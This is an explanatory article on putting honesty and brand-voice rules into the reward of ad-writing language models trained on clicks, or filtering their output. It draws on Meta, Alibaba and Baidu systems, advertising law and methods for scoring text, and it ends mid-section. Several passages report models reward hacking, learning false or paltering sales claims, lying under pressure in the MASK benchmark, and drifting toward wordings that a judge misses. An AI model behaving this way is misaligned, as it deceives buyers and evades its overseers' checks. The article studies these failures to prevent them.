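# Building Brand Voice and Honesty Rules into the Objective of a Learning System, or Filtering Its Output

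## The learning loop and the places where a rule can act

Since 2024, Meta, Alibaba and Baidu have tested or deployed language models that write marketing text and learn from the public's response to it. The model writes versions of an advertisement, a product title or an e-mail. Software shows the versions to people and records who clicks or buys. An update then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that succeeded.

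Besides clicks and sales, the owner usually wants text that is honest and sounds like the company, a quality marketers call brand voice. A count of clicks measures neither honesty nor voice. The owner can make both part of what the system learns to maximise, or can let the system maximise clicks and then check the finished text before anyone else sees it.

The *objective* is the quantity that training maximizes. The *reward* is the score that each piece of output receives and that the system learns from. The *policy* is the trained model, viewed as a rule for choosing what to write in a given situation. A *built-in rule* is a requirement, such as honesty, that is part of the objective and so shapes what the system learns. A *filter* checks finished text and blocks or replaces whatever fails.

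### One turn of the loop

In this example, which uses invented figures, a shop sells a light rain jacket. The fabric is water-resistant, meaning it keeps out a shower but not long, heavy rain. A language model has written three advertisements for the jacket.

| Text | Wording | Click rate | Voice score | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Water-resistant and light enough for a pocket" | 3.4% | 0.85 | 0 |
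| B | "Stays dry in any storm" | 4.2% | 0.85 | 1 |
| C | "Jackets, jackets, JACKETS!!!" | 3.8% | 0.2 | 0 |

The click rate is the share of showings that end in a click. The voice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a text matches the brand's approved style. One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

1. Someone opens a page with room for an advertisement. The system records the context, such as the product and the search words.
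2. The policy writes a text for that context, or picks one from an existing stock.
3. The person clicks or does not. The system learns only this outcome, and never how the same person would have reacted to another text.
4. The outcome becomes a reward, say 1 for a click and 0 for none, and an update raises the probability of texts that earned more.

With clicks as the only reward, the loop settles on B, which gets 42 clicks per thousand showings against 38 for C and 34 for A. A rule about voice would not change that, since B sounds just as much like the brand as A. A rule against false claims, on its own, would remove B, but the loop would then settle on C, so the shop needs both rules to end up with A.

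Getting even this far takes a lot of traffic. After each text has been shown a thousand times, luck alone would put A ahead of B roughly one time in six. After ten thousand showings each, that would happen well under one time in a hundred. Much of the work in building real systems goes into handling this noise.

The update in step 4 can change the writer, or it can change only the choice among texts. A common tool for learning the choice is a *contextual bandit*, which picks one option per situation and learns from the result of that option only. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a bandit that chooses among four types of message encouraging exercise. For each decision, the algorithm takes in the context, randomly draws a plausible value for how well each type works, sends the type with the highest value, and revises its estimates when the outcome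 arrives. The random draw ensures that types with uncertain value still get tried. In one arm of a field study of health messages, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a bandit chose the type of message and learned from people's helpfulness ratings, while the language model that adapted the wording to each reader was not updated.

If only the selection learns and the stock of texts is fixed, someone can enforce a rule by reading A, B and C once and removing B. If the writer learns, it may produce new texts that nobody has read, such as "Bone dry, whatever the weather".

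### AdLlama, a writer trained on Facebook clicks

Meta's advertising software has a feature that suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The first version used a model that imitated a curated set of advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes that model's successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on click rates.

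They began with a reward model, a model that scores a text in place of a live audience. Facebook advertisers had long tested several human-written texts against one another with the same picture and the same target audience, so the team could attribute a difference in click rate to the wording. From variations with at least 2,000 showings each, they built about 7 million pairs with a winner and a loser. They then fitted a score r to every text so that

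P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean that each text has even odds of winning, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. On pairs outside the training data, the model picked the actual winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that predicted each text's click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn more reward, then changed the writer so as to maximise

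the average of [ r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y) ]

where x is the prompt built on the advertiser's text and y is the model's variation. The length term is there because the model otherwise drifted toward long texts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compute it, take the texts that the new policy writes, and average the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The result is zero when nothing has changed. The *KL penalty* thus charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from, at a rate β.

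The jacket shows what this penalty does and does not buy. Suppose the starting model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the reward is the click rate in percentage points. The policy that maximises reward minus β times KL gives each text a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). The shares come out like this:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
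| 0.5 | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

A heavy penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, while a light one allows B to dominate. B never falls below its initial 30% at any setting. The penalty is based on distance from the starting point, so it penalizes a true sentence that is new to the model as much as a false one. Developers mostly use it to protect the quality of the language. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) adds it because training for revenue alone may damage fluency and coherence. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Baidu system for search advertisements, gives much the same reason.

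At Meta, Jiang and colleagues found that training reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. They attributed this to *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. To avoid it, they stopped training at a point chosen using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human labelling.

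The live test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly assigned each advertiser to AdLlama or the imitation model. Click rates were 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%, so it is fairly certain that AdLlama raised click rates, but much less certain by how much. The AdLlama group also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8.

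The objective didn't measure truth or tone. Within the feature itself, the safeguard was the advertiser, who had to select each variation before the public saw it and could edit it first. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that following an advertiser's instructions, such as keeping a particular tone, would require an approach with several objectives, and they suggest that a future reward could account for how likely advertisers are to select a text. Such a reward would include some human judgement, though an advertiser may be happy to select a claim like "Stays dry in any storm" whether or not it is true.

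Meta has since moved toward brand voice in its products. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, reports a June 2026 launch of "brand-aware" tools that use a brand's earlier advertisements and posts as examples of its tone. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next". According to the trade site CMOtech UK, a component called Brand Memory learns a company's identity and tone from its past advertising. Imitating past advertisements can help with voice, but it helps with honesty only to the extent that those advertisements were honest.

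### Learning in rounds and learning continuously

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on a fixed archive, in what they call a single round of offline learning, and did not use the results of its own advertisements to train it further. A fuller version of the loop repeats the round, and Alibaba's title-writing system shows what one such round involves. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write five candidate titles for each of 200,000 products, then ran the million titles beside the human-written ones for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. They paired each candidate that beat the human-written title with that title, which gave 500,000 pairs, and trained the model to prefer the winners. The model's titles drew 0.46% fewer clicks than the human-written ones before this training, and 1.11% more after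 training and full deployment.

Much of Chen and colleagues' method deals with noise. In an earlier attempt with 50,000 pairs, the model's titles lost to the human titles more often than they won. Models trained on products with no more than 100 views ranked reliable test pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, against 57.6% for products with over 500 views. So they ran a duplicate of the whole experiment in parallel and gave half weight to any pair whose order did not hold in both.

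Continuous learning removes the pause between rounds. Barro and colleagues built such a system and tested it in simulation. A language model writes an advertisement for each arriving buyer, a second model helps set the price, and the simulated buyer decides whether to buy. The system learns from these outcomes in batches of 32, over 500 batches. In one experiment, simulated buyers were more likely to buy a steel bottle when the advertisement contained the word "durable", and the share of advertisements with that word rose from 82% to 97%. In another, the buyers' response depended on whether the advertisement disclosed the price. The share that did so rose from 35% to 98%, which raised expected revenue by 56%.

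These words are harmless, and the simulation fixed their value in advance. But the loop learned to use "durable" even though buyers' response to the word did not depend on whether the bottle was durable. It would have learned to use "unbreakable" just as readily if that word had increased sales. In experiments that train models on sales, deception has increased in this way.

*Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu system that falls between these two designs. The system, in use since late May 2026, writes descriptions for search advertisements. It retrains its click-prediction model daily on fresh logs, while the writing model produces texts in batches ahead of time. Between rounds, people can read a sample of the new model's texts before release. In a system that updates after every few dozen buyers, the rules have to work without that pause for review.

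### Where a rule can act

A rule can act at three places in this loop. It can be in the instructions the model receives before it writes ("do not say or imply that the jacket is waterproof"). It can be part of the objective, so that B gets less reward than it would from clicks alone. Or it can filter the finished text, blocking B before anyone sees it.

The Baidu system uses all of them. It instructs the model to write selling points that are faithful to the advertiser's web page. Its reward adds together pass-or-fail scores for relevant knowledge and consistency with that page, and the predicted click rate, with weights of 1, 2 and 5. Predicted click rates averaged around 12%, so the click term typically adds about 0.6 to the reward, while a pass on consistency adds 2. A false selling point would therefore need a very large increase in the predicted click rate to make up for failing the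 consistency check. The model also receives the reasons for a failure and can rewrite. In one example, a first draft for a piano seller included free shipping, the consistency check found no such offer on the seller's page, and the next draft left it out. Finally, a separate risk-control process uses trained models and over 100 rules to delete unsuitable texts before they enter the database.

Instructions are the easiest of these to write, but some evidence suggests they are weak on their own. Wei and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong general-purpose model from Google, the detailed quality criteria and some worked examples. About 56% of its descriptions passed the test for consistency with the web page, compared with 87% for the fully trained system. The comparison somewhat favors the trained system because the test used the same written criteria as the training reward, though with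 a different model as judge. That probably doesn't explain the whole 31-point gap.

Baidu built the rule into the reward and kept the filter, which still deleted 4.3% of the system's health texts and 2.7% of its financial texts each day. Some of those deletions may reflect strict criteria for sensitive subjects rather than real falsehoods.

### Alexander's argument for building rules in

Nicole Alexander, a professor at New York University and former global head of marketing at Meta, has argued that rules belong in the objective. Weaver (2026), in *When marketing AI finds vulnerability instead of value*, quotes her from a February 2026 interview: "The guardrails aren't a review step. They're part of the optimization itself." In Weaver's paraphrase, a system that optimises first and filters later pushes against its constraints, while one with the constraints inside the optimisation learns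 to reach its goal within them. The interview appeared on the blog of Writer, a company that sells AI with built-in guardrails, and it offers no experiment on this point, so her argument is best treated as a claim to be tested.

In the jacket example, suppose a filter catches nine out of ten false storm claims, whatever their wording, and its verdicts never reach the learner. The starting model writes B 30% of the time, so about 3 false texts get past the filter in every 100 attempts. The policy with the lightest KL penalty writes B 99% of the time, so about 10 get past. Training on clicks has more than tripled the number of false texts that get through, even though the filter still catches the same share of them.

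If a blocked text instead counts as zero reward, training discourages claims that the filter catches, as Alexander wants, and the rule has in effect become part of the objective. But if the filter reliably misses certain wordings, they keep their full click reward, and training will favour them. Any built-in rule has the same weakness wherever it scores text wrongly. Her argument is therefore strongest against a filter whose decisions the learner never receives, and it does not show that a built-in rule is safe.

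One industrial comparison gives her view some support. Wang and colleagues moved compliance rules from a clean-up step after writing into the reward itself. The new system's texts passed the platform's risk-control screening 93.98% of the time, against 82.70% for the earlier model with its clean-up step, and conversions also rose. But the earlier model learned by imitating successful advertisements and the new one by reinforcement, so the training method changed along with the place of the rule. A controlled test would train two copies of the same model in the same way on the same clicks, build the rule into the reward of one, put a filter behind the other, and count the false claims that reach readers.

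## Turning brand voice and honesty into scores

Software has to apply a rule to thousands of texts, whether the rule is in the reward or in a filter, so each text needs a number or a verdict. For example, someone has to produce the voice scores and the counts of false claims in the jacket table.

Voice is the company's own preference, and an advertisement can fit it more or less closely. The shop may choose to run a slightly off-brand advertisement because it sells well, and if the choice is bad, the shop bears most of the harm. Honesty is a duty to the reader, and the law also requires much of it. Someone who buys the jacket because of "Stays dry in any storm" and gets soaked on a long walk has been harmed for the sake of the shop's extra clicks, and the shop can't agree to that on the buyer's behalf. A voice score can therefore be weighed against clicks, but an honesty score has to work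 as a limit that applies however high the click rate is.

### Five ways to mislead someone about a jacket

Suppose the shop keeps a fact sheet on the jacket. The fabric is water-resistant, but it leaked after 15 minutes in a heavy-rain test. Nobody has measured how well it breathes. The jacket costs €49, plus €9 for delivery on every order, and the warehouse has 1,400 in stock.

| Type | Jacket example | Why it misleads |
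|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Stays dry in any storm" | The jacket leaked in heavy rain |
| Unsupported claim | "More breathable than other light jackets" | Nobody has measured this |
| Omission | "Yours for €49" | Every buyer also pays €9 for delivery |
| Paltering | "Tested in heavy rain" | The test took place, and the jacket failed it |
| False urgency | "Only 3 left" | The warehouse holds 1,400 |

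*Paltering* means misleading someone with statements that are each literally true. It overlaps with omission, since "Tested in heavy rain" misleads only because the advertisement leaves out the result. But a palterer uses a true statement to create a false belief, while someone who misleads by omission leaves an ordinary assumption uncorrected, such as that €49 is the full price.

False urgency is usually a false statement about stock or time. It needs its own row because the facts behind it change by the hour. "Only 3 left" may be true on Monday but false on Tuesday after a delivery, so a checker needs live stock figures as well as the fact sheet.

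### What the law asks

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive advertising. Its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983) sets three conditions for deception. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not need to show that the advertisement actually deceived anyone.

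The agency judges an advertisement by its *net impression*, the belief that the whole advertisement is likely to leave. The statement quotes an earlier ruling that the agency will look at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline, and fine print may not correct a misleading claim. If reasonable people could understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. "Tested in heavy rain" would be hard to defend under this standard. Even text A needs some care, because its true description could leave a false impression if many shoppers take "water-resistant" to mean "waterproof".

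The FTC allows puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. "The best thing to happen to rain" would probably count. But the FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in a television antenna advertisement, because the claims around it were so inflated that buyers might take the phrase as further support for them. The FTC (2016) restated the three conditions and the net-impression test in the Federal Register.

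If B gets more clicks than A because of the storm claim, then the claim changed what people did. That is evidence that the claim meets the materiality condition, so the extra clicks strengthen the case against B.

The matching rule in the European Union is in the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 6, an advertisement is misleading if it contains false information, or if it presents accurate information in a way that would probably give an ordinary shopper a false belief. In either case, it must also be likely to cause a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Article 7 covers omissions. When an advertisement gives enough information about the product and its price for someone to buy, delivery charges count as material information, and "Yours for €49" omits them. The article makes some allowance for formats with little space and for information the trader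 supplies elsewhere.

Article 12 of the European Union directive lets authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. A scoring system that fails unsupported claims is therefore closer to the law than one that fails only claims shown to be false. An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time to hurry the buyer.

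Amendments in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) have applied since 27 September 2026. They add durability, reparability, and environmental and social characteristics to the product features listed in Article 6, and they ban more practices. The shop can't call the jacket "eco-friendly" without further explanation unless the jacket has recognised excellent environmental performance. It can't write "made with recycled material" if only the packaging is recycled. It also can't promote the jacket as free of a chemical that the law bans from all jackets, even though the claim would be true.

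According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission proposed on 11 November to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty new obligations. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the new act would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, and that a parallel proposal would allow fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Article 6 of the 2005 directive already covers false information about availability, so writing "Only 3 left" is risky even now.

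### From a text to an honesty score

An automatic check can follow the same logic in four steps:

1. Split the text into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own.
2. Compare each claim with the fact sheet.
3. Label it *supported*, *unsupported* (the sheet doesn't settle it) or *contradicted*.
4. Write down what a reasonable reader would conclude from the whole text, and put those implied claims through steps 2 and 3 as well.

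Take the advertisement "Breathable, water-resistant and tested in heavy rain. Only 3 left at €49."

| Claim | Stated or implied | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket is breathable | Stated | Unsupported |
| The jacket is water-resistant | Stated | Supported |
| Someone tested it in heavy rain | Stated | Supported |
| Three are left | Stated | Contradicted |
| The price is €49 | Stated | Supported |
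| It will keep you dry in heavy rain | Implied | Contradicted |
| €49 is all you pay | Implied | Contradicted |

The text has four violations. Checking only the stated claims would have found two of them, because the paltering and the omission appear only in step 4. Text B has one violation by the same procedure. Text C has none, because "Jackets, jackets, JACKETS!!!" contains no claim that could be false.

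There is some evidence against simply giving a judge, a model that scores text, the advertisement and the fact sheet and asking whether the advertisement is honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of lying in language models, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a judge unreliable when asked directly whether two of a model's answers agreed. They instead had the judge translate each answer into a value for a fixed proposition, such as a poverty rate, and compared the values with ordinary code. The final automatic verdicts matched their hand-labelled ones in 86.4% of 150 examples. Working in steps also lets the shop see whether a wrong verdict came from a badly split claim or a gap in the fact sheet.

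Gaps in the sheet will be common at first. "Light enough for a pocket" is true of the jacket, but if the sheet has no entry for packed size, the check will label it unsupported. Failing such claims by default rejects some good copy until someone adds the missing entry, but that seems better than letting the policy make up details the sheet doesn't cover.

Step 4 is the hardest, because no fact sheet lists what readers will infer. The FTC often works out implied claims from the advertisement itself, but sometimes requires outside evidence of how consumers understand the ad. The shop can collect a small amount of this evidence by showing an advertisement to a few dozen people, asking how they think the jacket would perform in an hour of heavy rain, and comparing their answers with the implied claims the judge wrote down.

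### Error, lying and indifference to the truth

The label *contradicted* does not show why the text is false. The fact sheet may be wrong, for example because a supplier wrongly reported the fabric as waterproof, and the policy may have repeated it faithfully. In that case, the shop should correct the sheet. Or the sheet may be right and the policy may have written something else, in which case the likely cause is the reward.

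Ren and colleagues built MASK to separate these cases. They define inaccuracy as a belief that does not match the truth, and lying as a statement that does not match the speaker's belief, made to get someone to accept it. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. For each of 1,500 examples, they gave the model a prompt that pressured it to state something false, and asked about the same fact three times neutrally. They counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted the neutral ones.

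They tested 30 models from early 2025 or before, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten well-known models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Newer models may score quite differently, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still matters when choosing a model for this work, because a model that knows more about jackets will not necessarily write more honestly about them.

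One of the benchmark's six categories resembles advertising. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises it as giving the model specific facts privately in its instructions and encouraging it to tell the user a false story. A policy that has the fact sheet in its prompt and earns reward for clicks is in a similar position. The shop can run its own version of the test by asking the policy several times, outside any advertising task, whether the jacket keeps out long, heavy rain. If the policy answers "no" but still writes B for the ad, giving it better information won't help.

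MASK measures only explicit falsehoods, so it would miss "Tested in heavy rain" and "Yours for €49". Distinguishing lies from errors helps the shop find the cause of a falsehood, but it does not excuse the falsehood. Under the European Union directive, authorities can be given the power to stop a misleading practice without proof of intent or negligence, so the honesty score should count innocent falsehoods as well as knowing ones.

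A third possibility is that the text departs from what the model knows, in either direction. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In its main experiment, which resembles the shop's situation, an assistant helps someone choose among three products. The assistant sees a complete or partial table of product features, while the shopper sees only the prices. For the cheapest product, the experimenters set the shopper's desired feature to "present", "absent" or "unknown". These settings correspond closely to the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unsupported".

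They compared small models before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, training that rewards answers people rate highly. The reward here was the shopper's immediate satisfaction. These are the rates at which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
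| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers getting the top rating. The training had not made the model noticeably more confused about the products. When Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from multiple-choice questions, they found that the beliefs had deteriorated much less than the link between beliefs and claims. They measure the weakness of that link with an index, 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability the model puts on a statement and whether it asserts the statement. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs exactly (or invert them exactly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means that the two are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

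Paltering increased the most of the four kinds of misleading language in the study, by 57.8%. Unverified claims rose 55.6%, empty rhetoric 39.8% and vague qualifiers such as "may help" 26.8%. Paltering also became more harmful after training. A regression estimated how much worse off shoppers' choices left them when an answer contained each kind of language, holding the other three fixed. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the one for unverified claims changed little, from −0.58 to −0.53. A shop that scores only stated claims would therefore miss the kind of language that hurt these shoppers most.

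The increases were much smaller on the study's other tests; paltering rose 7.9% on a set of 2,400 varied assistant scenarios. The trained models were also small ones from 2023 and 2024, and they were rewarded for satisfaction rather than clicks. But a click is, if anything, a more immediate signal than a satisfaction rating, because people click before they learn anything more about the product. In a separate experiment with larger commercial models, prompts that asked the assistant to serve both the user and a company's interests raised all four kinds of misleading language without any further training, and every prompt for an advertisement contains some of that conflict.

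### Measuring voice

The standard for a brand's voice is whatever the company's editors would approve, since no regulator or fact sheet defines it. Scoring voice therefore means predicting the editors' judgement.

A readability formula is the cheapest proxy. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted a model's replies to sound natural when read aloud, and measured this with the Flesch reading-ease score:

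206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

This formula gives B about 100, A about 43 and C about 35, where higher scores mean easier text. It does put C last, but it scores B far above A, although the shop rates their voice equally. A also jumps to 61 if the software counts "water-resistant" as two words. After training on only 100 examples, most versions of Marquardt and Brule's model passed the researchers' threshold on over 90% of replies. They had selected those examples with the same formula, though, so the result mostly shows how quickly a model can learn to satisfy a formula.

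**A written checklist** captures more. An editor turns the style guide into questions with yes-or-no answers and gives each a weight, and a judge answers them for each text. This one would produce the voice scores in the jacket example:

| Question | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it under ten words? | 0.20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it avoid capitals and exclamation marks for emphasis? | 0.25 | yes | yes | no |
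| Does it name a specific benefit? | 0.25 | yes | yes | no |
| Does it avoid repeating itself? | 0.15 | yes | yes | no |
| Does it speak to the reader as "you"? | 0.15 | no | no | no |
| **Voice score** | | **0.85** | **0.85** | **0.20** |

With a checklist, anyone can see why a text lost points, and changing the brand's voice means editing the list. But a checklist covers only what someone thought to write down, so a text can pass every question and still sound wrong to an editor.

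Asking the judge for its overall opinion may be an unreliable way to fill that gap. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested how well this works for writing quality in general, using 4,729 pairs of texts with human verdicts on which was better. General-purpose models without special training agreed with those verdicts between 40.9% (GPT-4o) and 64.3% (OpenAI's o3) of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the disagreement came from the models favoring AI writing. On one set of pairs that compared human writing with AI writing, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts only 7.5% of the time. Giving it five worked examples raised its overall agreement to 54.3%. Today's models may well do better, but a company should test one before relying on it to answer an open question about style. Narrow questions like those in the checklist leave much less room for the judge's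 general preferences to affect the score.

**A classifier** trained on approved and rejected copy learns the voice from the company's past decisions, so nobody has to put it into words. It returns the probability that an editor would approve a new text, which can serve directly as the voice score. But it will learn anything that separates the approved texts from the rejected ones. If lawyers rejected many of the texts for overclaiming, the voice score will partly measure honesty. If most of the rejected texts were machine drafts and most of the approved ones came from people, the classifier may learn to recognise machine drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues incidentally showed this when they tested Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on their benchmark. It scored 65%, slightly ahead of o3, because it was almost perfect on pairs of human and AI writing, though close to random on the rest.

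**A reward learned from editors' changes** avoids some of this. When an editor reworks a draft, the two versions are about the same product and mostly make the same points, so they differ largely in the writing. The editor has also judged the new version to be better than the old one. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited and scored from 1 to 10 before and after. They trained a fairly small model on 1,000 of these pairs to pick the better version and predict the scores, and it reached 74.3% on the benchmark.

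That average combines five datasets, and the trained model's lead over o3 comes from two of them, the human-against-AI pairs and a set of edited paragraphs from the same collection as the training data. On the other three, o3 did as well or better. This matters less for brand voice than it would for a general test of writing, because a company wants to reproduce its own editors' judgement on its own kind of copy.

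Chakrabarty and colleagues then checked the learned reward against new human judgements. Nine professional writers ranked sets of three texts, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Their rankings matched the order of the reward scores 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when two texts' scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when it was over three points.

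So a learned reward of this kind can tell a good text from a poor one fairly well, but is of little use for ranking two texts of similar quality. For the jacket, it should score A well above C, but a difference of 0.02 between two decent texts is mostly noise, and a system that maximises the score will optimise for that noise unless something restrains it. The study measured general writing quality, so a reward for one brand's voice could be more or less accurate.

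A company that is just starting will probably have a style guide and few recorded edits, so the checklist is the natural first choice. From then on, the company can save every edit and note the reason for it, which keeps factual corrections out of the data on voice. About a thousand pairs were enough for Chakrabarty and colleagues to train something useful.

### How often the judge is wrong

All of these scores have errors, which the shop can estimate by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's labels. A *miss* is a dishonest text that the judge passes, and a *false alarm* is an honest text that it flags. Suppose people label 200 jacket advertisements without seeing the judge's verdicts. The shop deliberately includes many dishonest advertisements in this set because they are rare in normal output.

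| Human label | Texts | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement or false urgency | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Unsupported claim | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Omission or paltering | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Honest | 150 | 6 | 144 |

The judge missed 5 of the 50 dishonest texts (10%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 150 honest ones (4%). It caught every plainly false statement but missed 4 of the 15 cases of omission or paltering (27%). With so few texts, these rates are rough estimates. Five misses in 50 are consistent with a true miss rate of about 4% to 21%, so a launch audit may need a much larger sample.

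Even with the good rates in the table, most of the judge's flags can be wrong in live use, where most texts are honest. Suppose 2% of 10,000 new texts are dishonest. The judge flags 180 of those 200 texts and, at a 4% false-alarm rate, 392 of the 9,800 honest ones, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. If flagged texts lose reward, the policy will be penalized mostly for honest copy, and it may learn to avoid harmless phrases that trigger false flags.

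The same figures let the shop correct the judge's count. It flagged 572 texts, or 5.72%, which overstates the problem almost threefold. A better estimate is

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives (0.0572 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.04) = 0.02, the 2% in the example. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new texts as on the labelled sample. That can fail during training, because a policy tends to drift toward wordings that the judge wrongly passes, so the shop has to label fresh texts from the current policy.

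Human labels are imperfect too, most of all for paltering and other subtle forms. Liang and colleagues had people label misleading language and found very little agreement among them, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the type. Part of that is luck, since two labellers who pass almost everything will agree on most texts. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

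kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The jacket judge agrees with people on 189 of 200 texts, or 94.5%. Chance alone would produce about 62% agreement, so its kappa is 0.85. Kappa for Liang and colleagues' judge ranged from 0.21 to 0.80.

When at least 80% of the human labellers agreed, that judge matched them every time. Its errors were all in disputed cases, so a shop that dropped disputed texts from its sample would overestimate the judge's accuracy and learn nothing about paltering. It is better to have several people label each text and to keep the split votes. If three of five labellers think that "Tested in heavy rain" promises a dry walk, the line isn't safe to publish, even though the other two disagree.

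For voice, the shop can usually test the judge by comparing pairs of texts and counting how often the judge gives the higher score to the one the editors prefer, at both small and large gaps in score. If the shop sets a minimum voice score, say 0.7, it can count misses and false alarms in the same kind of table. Mistakes about voice do less harm than mistakes about honesty, so the shop can accept a less accurate judge for voice.

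## Writing the rules into the objective

A training algorithm maximises a single number, so the shop must combine the click rate, the voice score and the count of false claims into one. It can subtract a fixed amount for each false claim, or set a limit on them and let software calculate how much to subtract. It can also give no credit for clicks until a text passes a check, or rank its criteria so that clicks only decide between texts that tie on all the more important ones.

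Assume for now that the shop enforces voice with a floor, so a text with a voice score under 0.7 gets no reward. This rules out C, which scores 0.2. The remaining choice is between A, which has a click rate of 3.4% and no false claims, and B, which has a click rate of 4.2% and one false claim.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest built-in rule is

reward = click rate − w × number of false claims

where w is the *penalty weight*, the amount of reward a text loses for each violation. With click rates in percentage points, the rewards are:

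| Penalty weight | A | B in a normal week | B in a sale week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

B still wins at a weight of 0.5 but loses at 1.0. The switching point is 0.8, the gap between the two click rates. If a sale week lifts B to 4.6% and leaves A where it was, the switching point moves to 1.2, and B wins again by 3.6 to 3.4 with the weight still at 1.0. The shop hasn't changed the rule, but a fixed penalty can't prevent a lie that gains more clicks than the penalty subtracts.

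The judge's mistakes also raise the switching point. The shop's audit found a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. At those rates, B loses 0.9w on average and A loses 0.04w, so the weight w has to exceed 0.8 / 0.86, or 0.93. For omissions and paltering, where the judge missed 27%, w has to exceed about 1.15.

The KL penalty is another reason to set the weight well above 0.8. It keeps the policy close to the starting model, which writes B a third of the time once C is removed. At β = 0.5 and a penalty weight of 1.0, the trained policy still writes B 25% of the time, even though A has a higher reward. Raising the weight to 3 reduces this to 0.6%.

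A fixed penalty is easy to build and gives every text a graded signal. A draft with two false claims scores worse than a draft with one, so the policy can improve step by step. A fixed penalty also suits requirements that the shop is free to trade against sales. If the shop dropped the voice floor and added v × voice score to the reward instead, A would beat C whenever v exceeded about 0.62, and the shop could reasonably pick any value it liked. The penalty can also apply to single words instead of the whole text, as in the Baidu system that Wang and colleagues describe.

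### A limit and its multiplier

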